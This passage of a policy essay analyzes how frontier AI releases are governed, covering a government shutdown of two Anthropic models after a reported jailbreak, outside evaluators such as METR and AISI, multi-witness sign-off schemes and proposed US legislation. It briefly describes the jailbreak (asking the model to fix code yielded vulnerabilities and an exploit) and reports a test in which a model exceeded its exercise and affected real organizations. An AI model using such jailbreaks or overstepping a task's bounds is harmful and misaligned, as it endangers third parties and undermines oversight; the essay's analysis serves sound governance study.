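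Representative Lori Trahan, who co-sponsored a bill for civilian oversight, said AI governance belongs in an agency "where it can be seen and questioned" (quoted in Nolan, 2026). A published signing policy would address her complaint by naming the reviewers and stating what each must confirm, without revealing the classified tests.

### Three days on the market

None of this framework existed when Anthropic released Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on June 9. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that the two share an underlying model. Anthropic released Fable 5 to the general public with strong safeguards. It gave Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards, only to a small group of partners that used it for defensive cybersecurity under a program called Project Glasswing.

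Fable 5's safeguards included classifiers, smaller AI systems that block requests or answers that look dangerous. Anthropic set them to block many harmless requests too, so that someone who narrowly got past them would usually get answers only to those harmless requests, not access to the abilities Anthropic most wanted to protect.

Before the launch, the US government, the UK AI Security Institute, several private organizations and Anthropic's own staff together spent thousands of hours trying to defeat the safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). (There is a separate dispute about the British testing.) None of them found a universal jailbreak, a technique that unlocks a wide range of blocked abilities. Anthropic said at launch that someone would probably find one eventually, and that narrower jailbreaks were likely.

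Researchers at Amazon then found a way to make Fable 5 identify several software vulnerabilities. In one case, the model also wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw. By Anthropic's account, the researchers essentially asked the model to read a particular set of code and fix any problems. Amazon's warning is more credible because the company offers Claude through its cloud service and so had a commercial reason to keep quiet. But reporting the weakness did not in itself amount to asking for a shutdown.

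The main events followed quickly, and overlapped with a second dispute over OpenAI's GPT-5.6:

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| June 2 | Trump signs Executive Order 14409 |
| June 9 | Anthropic releases Fable 5 and Mythos 5 |
| June 12 | The government imposes export controls, and Anthropic disables both models |
| June 26 | Some US organizations regain Mythos 5; OpenAI starts a restricted preview of GPT-5.6 |
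| June 30 | The Commerce Department lifts the controls |
| July 1 | Fable 5 returns worldwide |
| July 9 | OpenAI's date for the public launch of GPT-5.6 |

The government's directive reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on a Friday. It barred all foreign nationals from using the two models, including those living in the United States and those working for Anthropic. The company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone's access to both models.

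Export controls were poorly suited to the problem. An American could use the same jailbreak to look for the same vulnerabilities without violating the directive, while partners using Mythos 5 to defend computer systems lost access to it. The law firm Greenberg Traurig called the directive "an escalation in the use of export controls" in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*.

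### Two accounts of the shutdown

Two days later, a senior administration official blamed the export controls on Anthropic's "recklessness", saying the company's reaction to concerns about Fable 5 had led to them and damaged the government's trust (Lawrence, 2026, *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*). On this account, the government was responding to Anthropic's behavior as well as its model's capabilities.

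Anthropic called the directive a misunderstanding. It said the letter gave no details of the security concern and that officials had offered only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak. The vulnerabilities in the demonstration it reviewed were minor and already known, and other public models could find them without a jailbreak. When Anthropic later tested the one exploit, every model it tried, including the less capable Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration.

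The company and the government had evidently talked before the directive, but neither of Anthropic's posts describes how the company responded in those calls. Anthropic's technical evidence therefore does not address the charge of recklessness. Both accounts could be true, since the flaw might have been minor and Anthropic might still have seemed too dismissive of it. In that case, the government withdrew the model largely because it had lost confidence in the developer, which no test of the model could have predicted.

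Earlier in the year, Anthropic had refused to let the US military use its models for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and relations had broken down (LBC's *Anthropic disables top-tier AI models after US government orders limiting foreign access*). The dispute makes retaliation a plausible motive but does not prove it. The restrictions on OpenAI later that month are evidence that the government's concerns extended beyond one company.

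### What changed before the return

Anthropic trained a new classifier to block the technique Amazon had reported, and it did so in more than 99 percent of cases. If the classifier blocks a request, the user receives a notice, and an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead. However, the classifier also blocks a larger number of harmless requests during ordinary programming.

The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which evaluates AI models for the government, tested both the old and the new safeguards. Anthropic says CAISI's researchers agreed that both were "extraordinarily strong". If that is accurate, the shutdown is harder to understand, because the old safeguards were in place on June 12.

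Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said Anthropic would actively look for and fix security problems, contribute to standards for later models and tell officials about malicious activity, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return*. Anthropic said it would also give officials earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards, and provide staff and computing power for government testing.

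With Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners, Anthropic began drafting a common scale for judging jailbreaks. It has four criteria:

- how much ability the jailbreak adds beyond what existing tools offer
- how many kinds of attack it helps with
- how little effort it takes to turn into a real attack
- how easily other people could find it

By Anthropic's account, Amazon's technique would score low on the first criterion, because weaker models could do the same things. It might score high on the last, because asking a model to fix code is an obvious thing to try. A scale agreed before June 12 would at least have shown where Anthropic and the government disagreed. But the companies drafting the scale have a stake in how severe their own models' failures look.

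Lutnick wrote that the government had worked with Anthropic "to analyze and approve Fable 5" (Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*). But he warned in his letter that the controls could return if "circumstances change" or if Anthropic failed to keep its commitments (Noqta, 2026).

The public still does not know why the jailbreak justified a recall if Anthropic is right that it added so little. The public also does not know why the controls covered Mythos 5, whose approved users already had access to a version with fewer safeguards. The government has not said whether the new classifier would have been enough without the promises. The next developer therefore can't tell whether it needs better safeguards, better relations with officials or both.

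### GPT-5.6: a request with a veto in the background

While Fable 5 was still offline, two White House offices asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to a small set of government-approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) describes this as the first time the US government had asked an American company to restrict a model before launch.

OpenAI began a preview of GPT-5.6 with about 20 companies on June 26. According to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026), OpenAI had been showing the model to officials for a month and had expected a staggered release, but not such tight limits. Axios reported that the government had approved the participants. In *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), OpenAI said only that it had shared their participation with the government. TechSpot noted that the criteria for choosing the companies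 were unclear.

OpenAI rated the model below its "Critical" level for cybersecurity. In tests involving the Chromium and Firefox browsers, the strongest version, Sol, found bugs and some components of an attack but did not produce a complete working attack by itself. OpenAI said it phased the release partly because such tests can't cover every way people might use a model. The company might therefore have been cautious even without the government's request, though it probably would not have started with only 20 customers.

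CAISI did further tests, and OpenAI sent technical experts to Washington to answer questions. On July 7, a source told Axios that the administration had cleared OpenAI to launch broadly, which OpenAI planned to do two days later. A White House official rejected this description, saying that "No such permission is required or granted" and that release decisions "rest entirely with the companies". A week earlier, Lutnick had publicly used the word "approve" about Fable 5.

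As the official said, the executive order did not require OpenAI to get permission, and OpenAI called its arrangement voluntary, in contrast to Anthropic's (Fortune (2026)). But OpenAI received the request less than two weeks after the government had forced its main rival's best models off the market, and a company in that position has good reason to treat a request as a requirement. OpenAI said it did not want this kind of process to become "the long-term default".

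Unlike with Claude Fable 5, the government raised its concerns about GPT-5.6 before general release, so the delay did not take a working product away from anyone. A delay for lack of approval before launch usually does less harm than a recall afterward. Still, users received no clear reason for the GPT-5.6 delay.

### The case against a discretionary veto

A commentary from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, calls the result a "licensing system in disguise". It also opposes formal licensing, arguing that companies could capture the regulator and politicians could punish businesses they dislike. But a regulator set up by Congress must normally work within defined powers, publish its reasons and allow appeals. Anthropic had to negotiate in private, and its customers learned about the alleged jailbreak from press reports.

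The commentary is right that without written reasons, other developers can't learn what to fix, outside experts can't find mistakes in the reasoning, and officials can treat the next model differently without having to explain the change. Its claim that the Fable 5 case shows companies will suffer if they refuse voluntary testing is less convincing. Anthropic says it did let the government test the safeguards before release, and OpenAI had cooperated for a month. The more worrying possibility is that cooperation gives a developer no assurance.

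The uncertainty also gives officials bargaining power, which they could use to obtain concessions unrelated to safety. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public after a funding round that valued it at $965 billion. Fortune (2026) reported that the sale could be hindered by the risk that the government could turn off Anthropic's models "whenever it sees fit". The commitments Anthropic published all concern security, so their text shows no sign of unrelated concessions.

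There are good arguments for leaving the government some discretion. It may need to act within hours, before experts can agree on a report. It may have secret intelligence that an enemy is already using a jailbreak, and publishing the details too early could help other attackers. These arguments justify acting first and explaining later, but they are weaker reasons for giving no explanation after Anthropic had publicly described the technique and blocked it.

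In its statement on the day of the shutdown, Anthropic said the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a process set by law that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

Mingyan Liu's *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (Federation of American Scientists, 2026) makes a different objection, to the executive order itself. It argues that the NSA's director both sets the standard for a covered frontier model and decides which models meet it, so nobody with outside expertise would catch an error. The order is clearer about who sets the threshold than about who applies it to each model, but the law firm Ropes & Gray (2026) also reads it as giving the director the final say.

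Liu proposes that federally funded research centers, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, assess the models while government agencies keep the final decision. These centers do not depend on AI developers for money, and they already have secure facilities. But the Department of Defense, which oversees the NSA, would designate the assessors, who already work with the agencies they would be checking. They might catch a technical mistake, but they would be poorly placed to resist an administration that had already decided. The proposal also would not have changed what happened to Fable 5, because the Commerce Department controlled the exports without needing an NSA designation.

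### What named witnesses could have changed

Anthropic alone approved Fable 5 for sale, and the government's refusal alone took it off the market. Government testers had examined the safeguards before release, but the release did not require their signature. They had no formal way to record any doubts, and even if they had none, Anthropic had no signed statement from them to cite three days later.

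If five witnesses had tested the model, with three signatures needed for release, the extra testers would have made it more likely that someone found Amazon's technique. But several outside groups had already spent a great deal of time on the safeguards, so calling the testers witnesses would not have guaranteed that they found it.

A threshold can also let a release go ahead after one witness has found a problem. Suppose each of the five witnesses has an independent 30 percent chance of discovering the technique and refuses to sign if it does. The chance that at least one discovers it is 1 − 0.7⁵, or about 83 percent. But stopping the release takes three refusals, and the chance that at least three witnesses discover it is only about 16 percent. If only one does, the other four can still approve the model without knowing about the problem. To prevent this, the witnesses would have to share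 their findings before signing and then repeat one another's tests.

Even a shared finding might not have stopped the release. Fable 5 would have passed a written criterion of "no known universal jailbreak" despite Amazon's report. It would have failed a criterion of "no known jailbreak of any kind", but so would every other advanced model, if Anthropic is right that none can fully resist jailbreaks. A more practical criterion might be that no known jailbreak gives users dangerous abilities they can't already get elsewhere. Witnesses could check this by trying the same task on older models, as Anthropic did after the shutdown. Going by Anthropic's results, Fable 5 would have met this criterion too.

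Written criteria would therefore have been more useful for settling what Amazon's discovery meant than for making it. The witnesses could have published a short statement that the technique existed, that weaker models could produce the same results and that they still supported the release. Or they could have found that Anthropic's comparison was wrong, which would have given the government a much better case for intervening.

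The witnesses' signatures would not have prevented the export controls, because the Commerce Department's legal power to stop a release did not depend on any agreement between Anthropic and its witnesses. But an unexplained order would have been harder to defend if several named organizations had just signed a contrary assessment, especially if one of them had been CAISI, which is part of the department that administered the controls.

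Really restraining the government would require a law that applied similar rules to withdrawing a model and releasing one. For example, the law could let one official suspend a hosted model for a few days. The suspension would lapse unless the required number of witnesses confirmed in writing that the model no longer met the published criteria. Some witnesses would need security clearances to examine secret evidence. The government would lose some freedom to act on a suspicion it could not support, and in a real emergency the witnesses might wrongly let a dangerous model back online.

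## Outside evaluators: what METR and the government institutes could attest

If frontier AI model releases required witnesses, likely candidates would include the nonprofit evaluator METR, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), and CAISI, which tests models for the US Commerce Department. All three already examine some models before public release. How much they could honestly sign depends on how long they have with a model, which version they receive, and whether they may publish what they find.

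### A few days with an early version

Developers usually describe outside tests in a system card, a document they publish alongside a new model. The blogger miclchen, in *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, collected the testing times given in these cards and in evaluators' own reports up to April 2026. An AI model did the research, and miclchen spot-checked it. Many developers disclose no times at all, so these examples may not be typical:

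| Model | Evaluator | Time reported |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | METR | Three weeks of testing, with first access four weeks before launch |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | AISI | Eight days |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | CAISI | One week, including at least two or three days of trying to provoke harmful behavior |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | AISI | Three working days |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | CAISI | One week |
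| GPT-5.5 (April 2026) | SecureBio, a biosecurity group | Eight days |

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI describes at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations of this kind. AISI had three days with Opus 4.6, or 15 percent of that. An evaluator with ready-made tests can run them quickly, and three days may be enough to notice a large jump in scores, but it leaves little time to investigate a strange result. Evaluators have had longer with some later models, including about a month for US officials with GPT-5.6.

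Apollo Research, another outside evaluator, gave no formal assessment of Opus 4.6 because it expected that developing the experiments it needed would take much longer than the time available. It received one version on January 24 and another on January 26. Anthropic reported the lack of an assessment in the system card and released the model on February 5. Under a *k*-of-*n* rule, Apollo's inability to reach a conclusion would have counted the same as a refusal to sign because it had found a danger.

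Evaluators also often test a version other than the one users get. miclchen notes that AISI had an early snapshot of Claude Sonnet 4.5, and that SecureBio tested two pre-release versions of GPT-5.5. A witness can sign the hash of the version it tested. To sign the final model, it would have to repeat at least some of its tests or accept the developer's assurance that the later changes did not matter. Even one day with the finished model would help, since the witness could run the same automated tests on both versions and see whether the scores changed.

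Safeguards can also differ between the model tested and the model released. AISI tested Claude Mythos 5 without the cybersecurity safeguards that Anthropic uses for general releases such as Fable 5, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). The model's task was to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. In 9 of 43 runs, it went beyond the exercise and affected real people and organizations. AISI had deliberately given it internet access, which was standard practice for such tests at the time but no longer is.

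This result is strong evidence about what the underlying model may do, but weaker evidence about Fable 5, whose users reach that model only through the safeguards. A witness would therefore have to state in its co-signature which configuration it had tested. The incident also shows that testing can do damage, so adding more witnesses would require rules for containing the models they test.

### Who controls publication

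AISI published its findings about Mythos 5 on August 4, eight weeks after Anthropic released the model. The institute can evidently publish results that embarrass a developer, though these came too late to affect the launch. The source for CAISI's favorable opinion of Fable 5's safeguards, by contrast, is Anthropic's account.

METR's terms changed several times in 2026. In February and March it ran a pilot study of the AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The companies gave it access to internal models and to the raw reasoning the models write while they work. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) states that, apart from exceptions marked in the text, the companies redacted nothing important to its conclusions.

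Anthropic had the right to veto publication of a review that METR published on October 20, or to redact any part of it, but did neither. By then, newer terms already covered other work. Anthropic had announced on October 15, in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), that a METR team was getting employee-like access and would publish its results. Boero (2026) reported in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* that the team has six members and that Anthropic cannot veto their conclusions.

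The company can still redact evidence from an evaluator's report. METR stated its main conclusions freely in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it aimed to keep out confidential information that could help other AI developers. METR had the right to disclose that redactions existed and whether its findings depended on the redacted material, and it added a table describing which important evidence it could and could not discuss.

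That arrangement is close to a co-signature. The public gets a named organization's verdict and has to take much of the reasoning on trust, so the choice of organization matters a great deal. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* states that it accepts no payment for this work, although developers provide access and free use of their models. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) concludes that it is not, because METR has too few staff, is too close to the company, and has only the authority that Anthropic chooses to give it. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to people at AI companies, and that it works from a shared research center that hosts some of those people.

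Gyges is right about authority, since Anthropic granted the access voluntarily and could end it. The charge of closeness is harder to assess. METR published criticism of Anthropic in 2026, which suggests that it doesn't approve whatever it sees. But criticism does the developer little harm if it delays nothing, and nobody yet knows how METR would behave if its refusal could hold up a launch worth billions of dollars.

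METR would also not be fully independent of the other witnesses. It is partnering with AISI, gives technical help to the European AI Office, and belongs to a consortium run by NIST, the US standards agency that houses CAISI. These ties are a sensible way to spread scarce expertise, but they also mean that a mistake in METR's methods could reach several other witnesses and become a common-cause error.

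### METR's split verdict on Anthropic's risk report

Anthropic published its second Risk Report, which is 186 pages long, in August 2026. METR's reviews of it cover the models Anthropic had on July 15. One section of the report deals with misalignment, the danger that a model pursues aims its developers did not intend. Anthropic raised its rating of this danger from "very low" to "low", according to the commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026).

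The misalignment section of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) rests on eight claims. One is that a model is very unlikely to have severe, undiscovered misalignment that affects its behavior in general. Others are that Anthropic's monitoring and other defenses would probably prevent a catastrophe if some misalignment existed. The report also lists ways it could be wrong, such as models recognizing tests more often than Anthropic believes.

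METR's best guess in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was that the risk was indeed low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. METR put less weight on safeguards or alignment training. It called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and was not confident that the report's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version also led METR to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

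Whether METR's review counts as a signature depends on the wording of the statement. METR could have signed "the risk from these models was low", but would have had to refuse "this report shows that the models are not misaligned". The review as a whole is best described as a conditional signature, in which METR agrees that the risk is low as long as the models' capabilities stay limited.

Every AI developer is working to make that condition false. Anthropic released a newer model, Claude Opus 5.5, on September 22, four weeks before the review came out. METR's verdict therefore applied to models the company had already begun to replace. A witness to a release would have to reach its verdict before launch.

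Jurkovic and colleagues also describe the review as "relatively lightweight" and based solely on Anthropic's internal report. METR could therefore find gaps in the argument but would probably have missed any test result the report left out. METR had agreed to the review before Anthropic offered its evaluators deeper access.

On November 5, METR published a second opinion on the same report, with much more access than before. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) covers the danger that AI makes AI research move faster than people can manage. METR again agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low, but it thought the models might plausibly have crossed an early warning threshold by July 15. If one witness statement had said that the risk was low and another that the models had not crossed the threshold, METR could have signed the first and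 withheld its signature from the second.

METR (2026) came closer to a refusal in May, when it concluded that Anthropic's previous report, from February, did not adequately support its claim that the risk from automated research was very low. Even then, METR was judging the report's argument, and the risk itself could still have been very low.

### What a yes-or-no answer would lose

Suppose a signing policy asked five witnesses whether a model's risk was low, and all five shared METR's October view. They would all sign, and the release would carry the same five signatures as one whose witnesses had strong evidence that its safeguards worked. But the approvals based on METR's view would all depend on the model's limited capabilities, so one unexpected leap in ability could invalidate them together.

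A bare refusal would be just as uninformative. If the five witnesses refused because the developer's evidence was weak, the public might think they had discovered a dangerous model. A yes-or-no answer would also hide how confident each witness is. A witness who is 60 percent sure that a release is acceptable and one who is 99 percent sure would both have to answer yes, unless the policy sets a minimum confidence level.

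There is still a good case for a simple yes or no. An enforcement point must either allow a release or block it, and a developer has a strong incentive to treat a heavily qualified opinion as a yes. Suppose two of five witnesses approve a model outright, two approve it only while a particular monitoring system is running, and one refuses. With a threshold of three, the release passes only if the conditional signatures count. The policy would need to settle this in advance, for example by counting a conditional signature only if the release manifest commits the developer to meeting the condition.

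A witness could sign a short text giving its verdict, the main reason for it, the evidence it saw and the events that would make the verdict lapse. For example, a ten-word heading in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarizes both parts of METR's October review: "METR Questions Risk Report Methodology But Affirms Risk is Low."

METR already ties some of its opinions to exact documents. In March, METR (2026) reviewed two dated versions of Anthropic's sabotage risk report for Opus 4.6 and promised a new review if the public version contained changes that materially affected its opinions. For the review, METR (2026) received five passages that Anthropic had kept from the public and answers to more than two dozen questions. Replacing the dates with hashes would make it easy for software to check which version an opinion covers, although a person would still have to decide which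 changes were material.

### Four levels of assurance

A signature would also mean more if readers knew how deeply the witness had looked. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, propose four AI Assurance Levels, or AALs, for this purpose. They rise with the auditor's access and with how little the auditor has to take on trust. The last column suggests the strongest statement a witness could reasonably sign at each level:

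| Level | What the audit involves | Possible co-signature |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | The best of current practice. The auditor relies heavily on information from the company and can speak mainly about one system. | "This version gave these results in our tests." |
| AAL-2 | More access to non-public information, less reliance on the company's statements, and a fuller look at risks across the company. | "We checked the developer's main safety claims, and we judge the remaining risk acceptable." |
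| AAL-3 | Fewer assumptions still, and coverage of the relevant systems, processes and risks throughout the company. | "Nothing important in the company's operations undermines that judgment." |
| AAL-4 | Enough verification to rule out significant deception by the company. | "Our judgment would hold even if the developer had tried to mislead us." |

Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as the starting point for frontier AI in general and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. They consider AAL-3 and AAL-4 not yet technically or organizationally feasible. Several of them work for organizations that already evaluate models, including METR and Apollo, and might do some of this auditing. That gives them useful experience, but also an interest in a larger market for audits.

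AAL-1 would be enough for a co-signature on checkable facts, such as a test score or a matching hash, but it is too weak to support a judgment that a release is acceptable, because so much of the evidence comes from the developer. METR's October review of the misalignment section looks like AAL-1 work at most. Its November assessment, which drew on extensive non-public data about how Anthropic operates, seems closer to AAL-2. No current witness could offer AAL-4, so for now co-signing would protect better against a developer's honest mistakes than against deliberate deception.

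Higher levels are also hard to reconcile with approving one model at a time. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to examine the whole company, because weak security or reckless internal use can cause harm even if a model is never released to the public. In a June progress report, METR (2026) also favored regular company-wide assessments over judging a single model at release. A co-signing system could combine both kinds of review. Witnesses could spend months examining the company, then only days checking that a new model and its safeguards still fit their findings.

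Such findings go out of date. Brundage and colleagues argue that an audit should state the assumptions it depends on and lapse automatically when one of them fails. For example, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* discloses that the company failed for eleven months to notice a gap in its classifiers. A witness that had approved those safeguards from documents alone would have been wrong for most of a year. One that sent test requests to the live service every week would have had a much better chance of noticing the gap.

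Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, doubts that evaluators have much to verify yet. Companies do not make standardized safety claims that outsiders could clearly confirm or refute, and there are no settled methods for measuring whether a powerful model might try to escape human control. Training may also have taught models to do well on the existing alignment tests. The objection is weaker for other dangers, such as help with cyberattacks, where testers can at least see whether an attack works. But on loss of control, even a witness with perfect access could offer only an opinion. Huo (2026), in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, also reports many open questions about the science and the evaluators' independence.

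Anthropic and Accenture, a consulting company, each expect to invest at least $1 billion in embedded evaluation over five years. But there are no rules yet for what embedded evaluators may see or how they should report it, as Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) acknowledges. Until there are common rules, two witnesses could sign the same statement after doing very different amounts of work.

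### When one government controls another's access

A witness also needs access to the model, and in September 2026 the US government tried to control when AISI would get it. On September 22, Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) describes a Politico report that the White House had asked both companies not to share the models with AISI until US authorities had tested them. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director.

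A senior US official told Politico that "they're American companies" and that this had been the policy for every new frontier model. That claim is hard to reconcile with the fact that AISI usually tests models before release, unless US testers had gone first and finished quickly. According to Kelly, it was also the second time in a month that Anthropic had not submitted a model to AISI. Neither company had confirmed the request when Kelly's article appeared.

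The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026) cites an October 11 Telegraph report that the administration had reversed the policy and that developers could again give AISI early access. The reversal did not give AISI a right to that access. An order like June's export controls, which barred all foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, could shut AISI out again with legal force.

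The effect of such a request under a co-signing system would depend on how the policy treated a missing witness. Suppose the witnesses are CAISI, AISI, METR and two private auditors, and a release needs three signatures. If the threshold stays at three, excluding AISI leaves four possible signers, so two refusals would block the release instead of three, and the developer would have a reason to restore AISI's access. If the threshold drops to two whenever a witness is absent, a government could make approval easier by excluding the witness it expected to object.

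Requiring AISI's signature for every release would create the opposite problem, because the US government could then stop a launch without giving a reason by asking the developer not to share the model with AISI. With a threshold of four out of five, excluding AISI would give each remaining witness a veto, including CAISI, which answers to the US government.

Two countries may have good reasons to test a model one after the other. Early models can have security-sensitive abilities, and each extra copy or account could be stolen. But the public learned of the September request only because people spoke to reporters. If each witness had to sign and date a receipt when it got access to a model, anyone could see that AISI's was missing, and the developer could be required to publish the reason.

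## Proposals to give outside bodies a veto

METR and the government institutes can examine a model, but in most cases the developer can release it regardless of what they find. Several proposals from 2026 would give an outside body more power to stop a release. They differ on who reviews the model, who appoints and pays the reviewer, whether the reviewer can block a release, and whether the developer can appeal. None of them requires several independent bodies to agree before a release.

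### A single standards body

In July 2026, Google DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, published *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*. It proposes a US standards body modeled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), an industry-funded private organization that polices stockbrokers under federal supervision. The body would write tests for dangerous capabilities, such as help with cyberattacks or biological weapons, and for signs of deception. It would also set the benchmark scores at which a model counts as frontier. AI companies would probably provide most of the funding, since the body would need expensive researchers and a great deal of computing power.

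Under Hassabis's proposal, developers would at first voluntarily share models for review up to 30 days before release. Fortune's *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis's FINRA for AI proposal gains momentum* (2026) describes the period as at least 30 days, but Hassabis's essay sets no minimum, so a developer could share a model only a week before release. Once the tests had proved "effective and robust", a frontier model would have to pass them before anyone could deploy it in the United States. The rule could cover foreign models and downloadable weights as well as hosted services.

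Hassabis wants independent technical experts and open-source representatives on the board but does not explain who would appoint them. His essay also describes no appeals process. At FINRA, a broker can appeal a disciplinary decision within the organization, then to the Securities and Exchange Commission, and finally in federal court. An AI standards body could copy this procedure, though a developer with a finished model would want an answer within days.

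According to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants a federal agency like the one that regulates aviation, with the power to block releases from the day it opens. Hassabis's slower start would give the standards body time to learn whether its tests work, but developers would keep the final decision in the meantime.

Hassabis hoped the body could be operating before the end of 2026, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026). The White House quickly took up the idea, and on July 20 Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026) reported that the administration was considering an independent regulator. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* says Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent helped develop the proposal. Officials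 circulated a draft executive order, but by late August it had stalled, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls*.

On September 29, President Trump and six AI companies signed a weaker measure, an accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The accord is voluntary and carries no penalties, and companies need not publish their audit results, according to PYMNTS's *AI Giants Sign Safety Pact With No Teeth* (2026). Trump also planned a 10-person board to oversee AI safety (The Straits Times, 2026, *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion*). In *Schellman CEO*, Desai (2026) asks who will audit the auditors under the accord. Desai's firm sells AI audits, but the question is fair. As of December 2026, the standards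 body with a veto is still only a proposal.

### Verifiers that the developer hires

An independent verification organization, or IVO, would be a private body that the government licenses to check AI developers. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, included IVOs in a June 2026 discussion draft, the Great American AI Act, and then in the *FRONTIER Act*, a bill they introduced in July (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026). The bill would set up two kinds of outside review.

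One proposal is a yearly compliance audit of frontier developers that, over three years, had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development. The auditor checks whether the company followed its own safety framework. The company picks the auditor, but neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's fee may not depend on the result.

IVOs would have the harder job of judging whether the company's safety measures are good enough. Their work covers developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over the same period, including models that only the company's staff use. The bill requires a model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk. Catastrophic risk means the risk of a single incident, such as a cyberattack the model carries out by itself, that kills or seriously injures more than 50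 people or does more than $1 billion in damage.

Each IVO would report at least every six months. It would send the report to the Commerce Department and the developer at the same time, so the developer could not suppress an unfavorable one. The IVO's lead assessor would sign the report and certify that it omits nothing important.

The developer would also choose its own IVO. A new Commerce Department official, the Under Secretary for AI Security, would license IVOs, check that they were independent of the AI industry and write rules on conflicts of interest. The bill's ban on fees that depend on the result appears only in its section on compliance audits, so it would apply to IVOs only if the Under Secretary's rules included it. The bill also has no provision to stop a developer from replacing a strict IVO with a more lenient one.

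An IVO could not block a model. It would recommend fixes, and the developer would have 14 days to describe what it was doing about them. The IVO would then have seven days to give an opinion on whether the response was adequate. The bill sets a fine for failing to respond but none for rejecting a recommended fix, although later regulations could make some fixes mandatory.

If the IVO found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to refer the case to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. The Secretary could suspend or restrict the model, with or without a referral, and the developer could contest the decision:

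1. The Secretary issues a provisional order, which takes effect as soon as the developer receives it. The developer normally gets a warning and a chance to fix the problem first, but the Secretary can skip this step if the danger is too urgent.
2. The developer has 10 days to request a hearing. The Secretary must decide within 30 days of the request, share the information behind the order, and show that adequate evidence supports it.
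3. The provisional order lapses after 45 days at most. To continue the suspension, the Secretary must issue a final order with written findings and publish it, with redactions where necessary. A final order lasts 90 days, and each renewal needs a new finding.
4. The developer can challenge the final order in the federal district court in Washington and then appeal.

No court could review a provisional order, except on constitutional grounds, until a final order replaced it. A developer could therefore lose a model for 45 days with no review outside the department that suspended it. The bill would still give developers much more protection than Anthropic had when export controls took Claude Fable 5 offline in June. It would also make its procedure the only way for any official, including the president, to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. An administration could still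 try to justify export controls on some other ground.

Releases would not have to wait for any of this. A developer would publish a report on each new model at or before launch, but would not need anyone's approval to release it. In September, LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill-tracking page, still listed the bill as pending before the House Energy and Commerce Committee. If it does not pass before the current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

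### Vetting before launch

Under the two Obernolte–Trahan texts, nobody has to decide before a model reaches the public whether to block it. This is the main complaint in *Check Before Launch* (Sexton, 2026), a memo from the center-left think tank Third Way. Sexton would require that decision for every frontier model and keep any model that failed off the market. Any refusal would have a time limit and be reversible where possible. Defenders of critical infrastructure would get access before the general public.

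Sexton considers two possible reviewers. CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing center, could easily use classified information, but its $15 million budget is too small for systematic reviews, so Sexton asks Congress for at least $100 million a year. The president could also still influence CAISI's decisions. Independent verification organizations (IVOs) would be less subject to White House influence, but they might become "rubber stamps" because the companies they reviewed would pay them.

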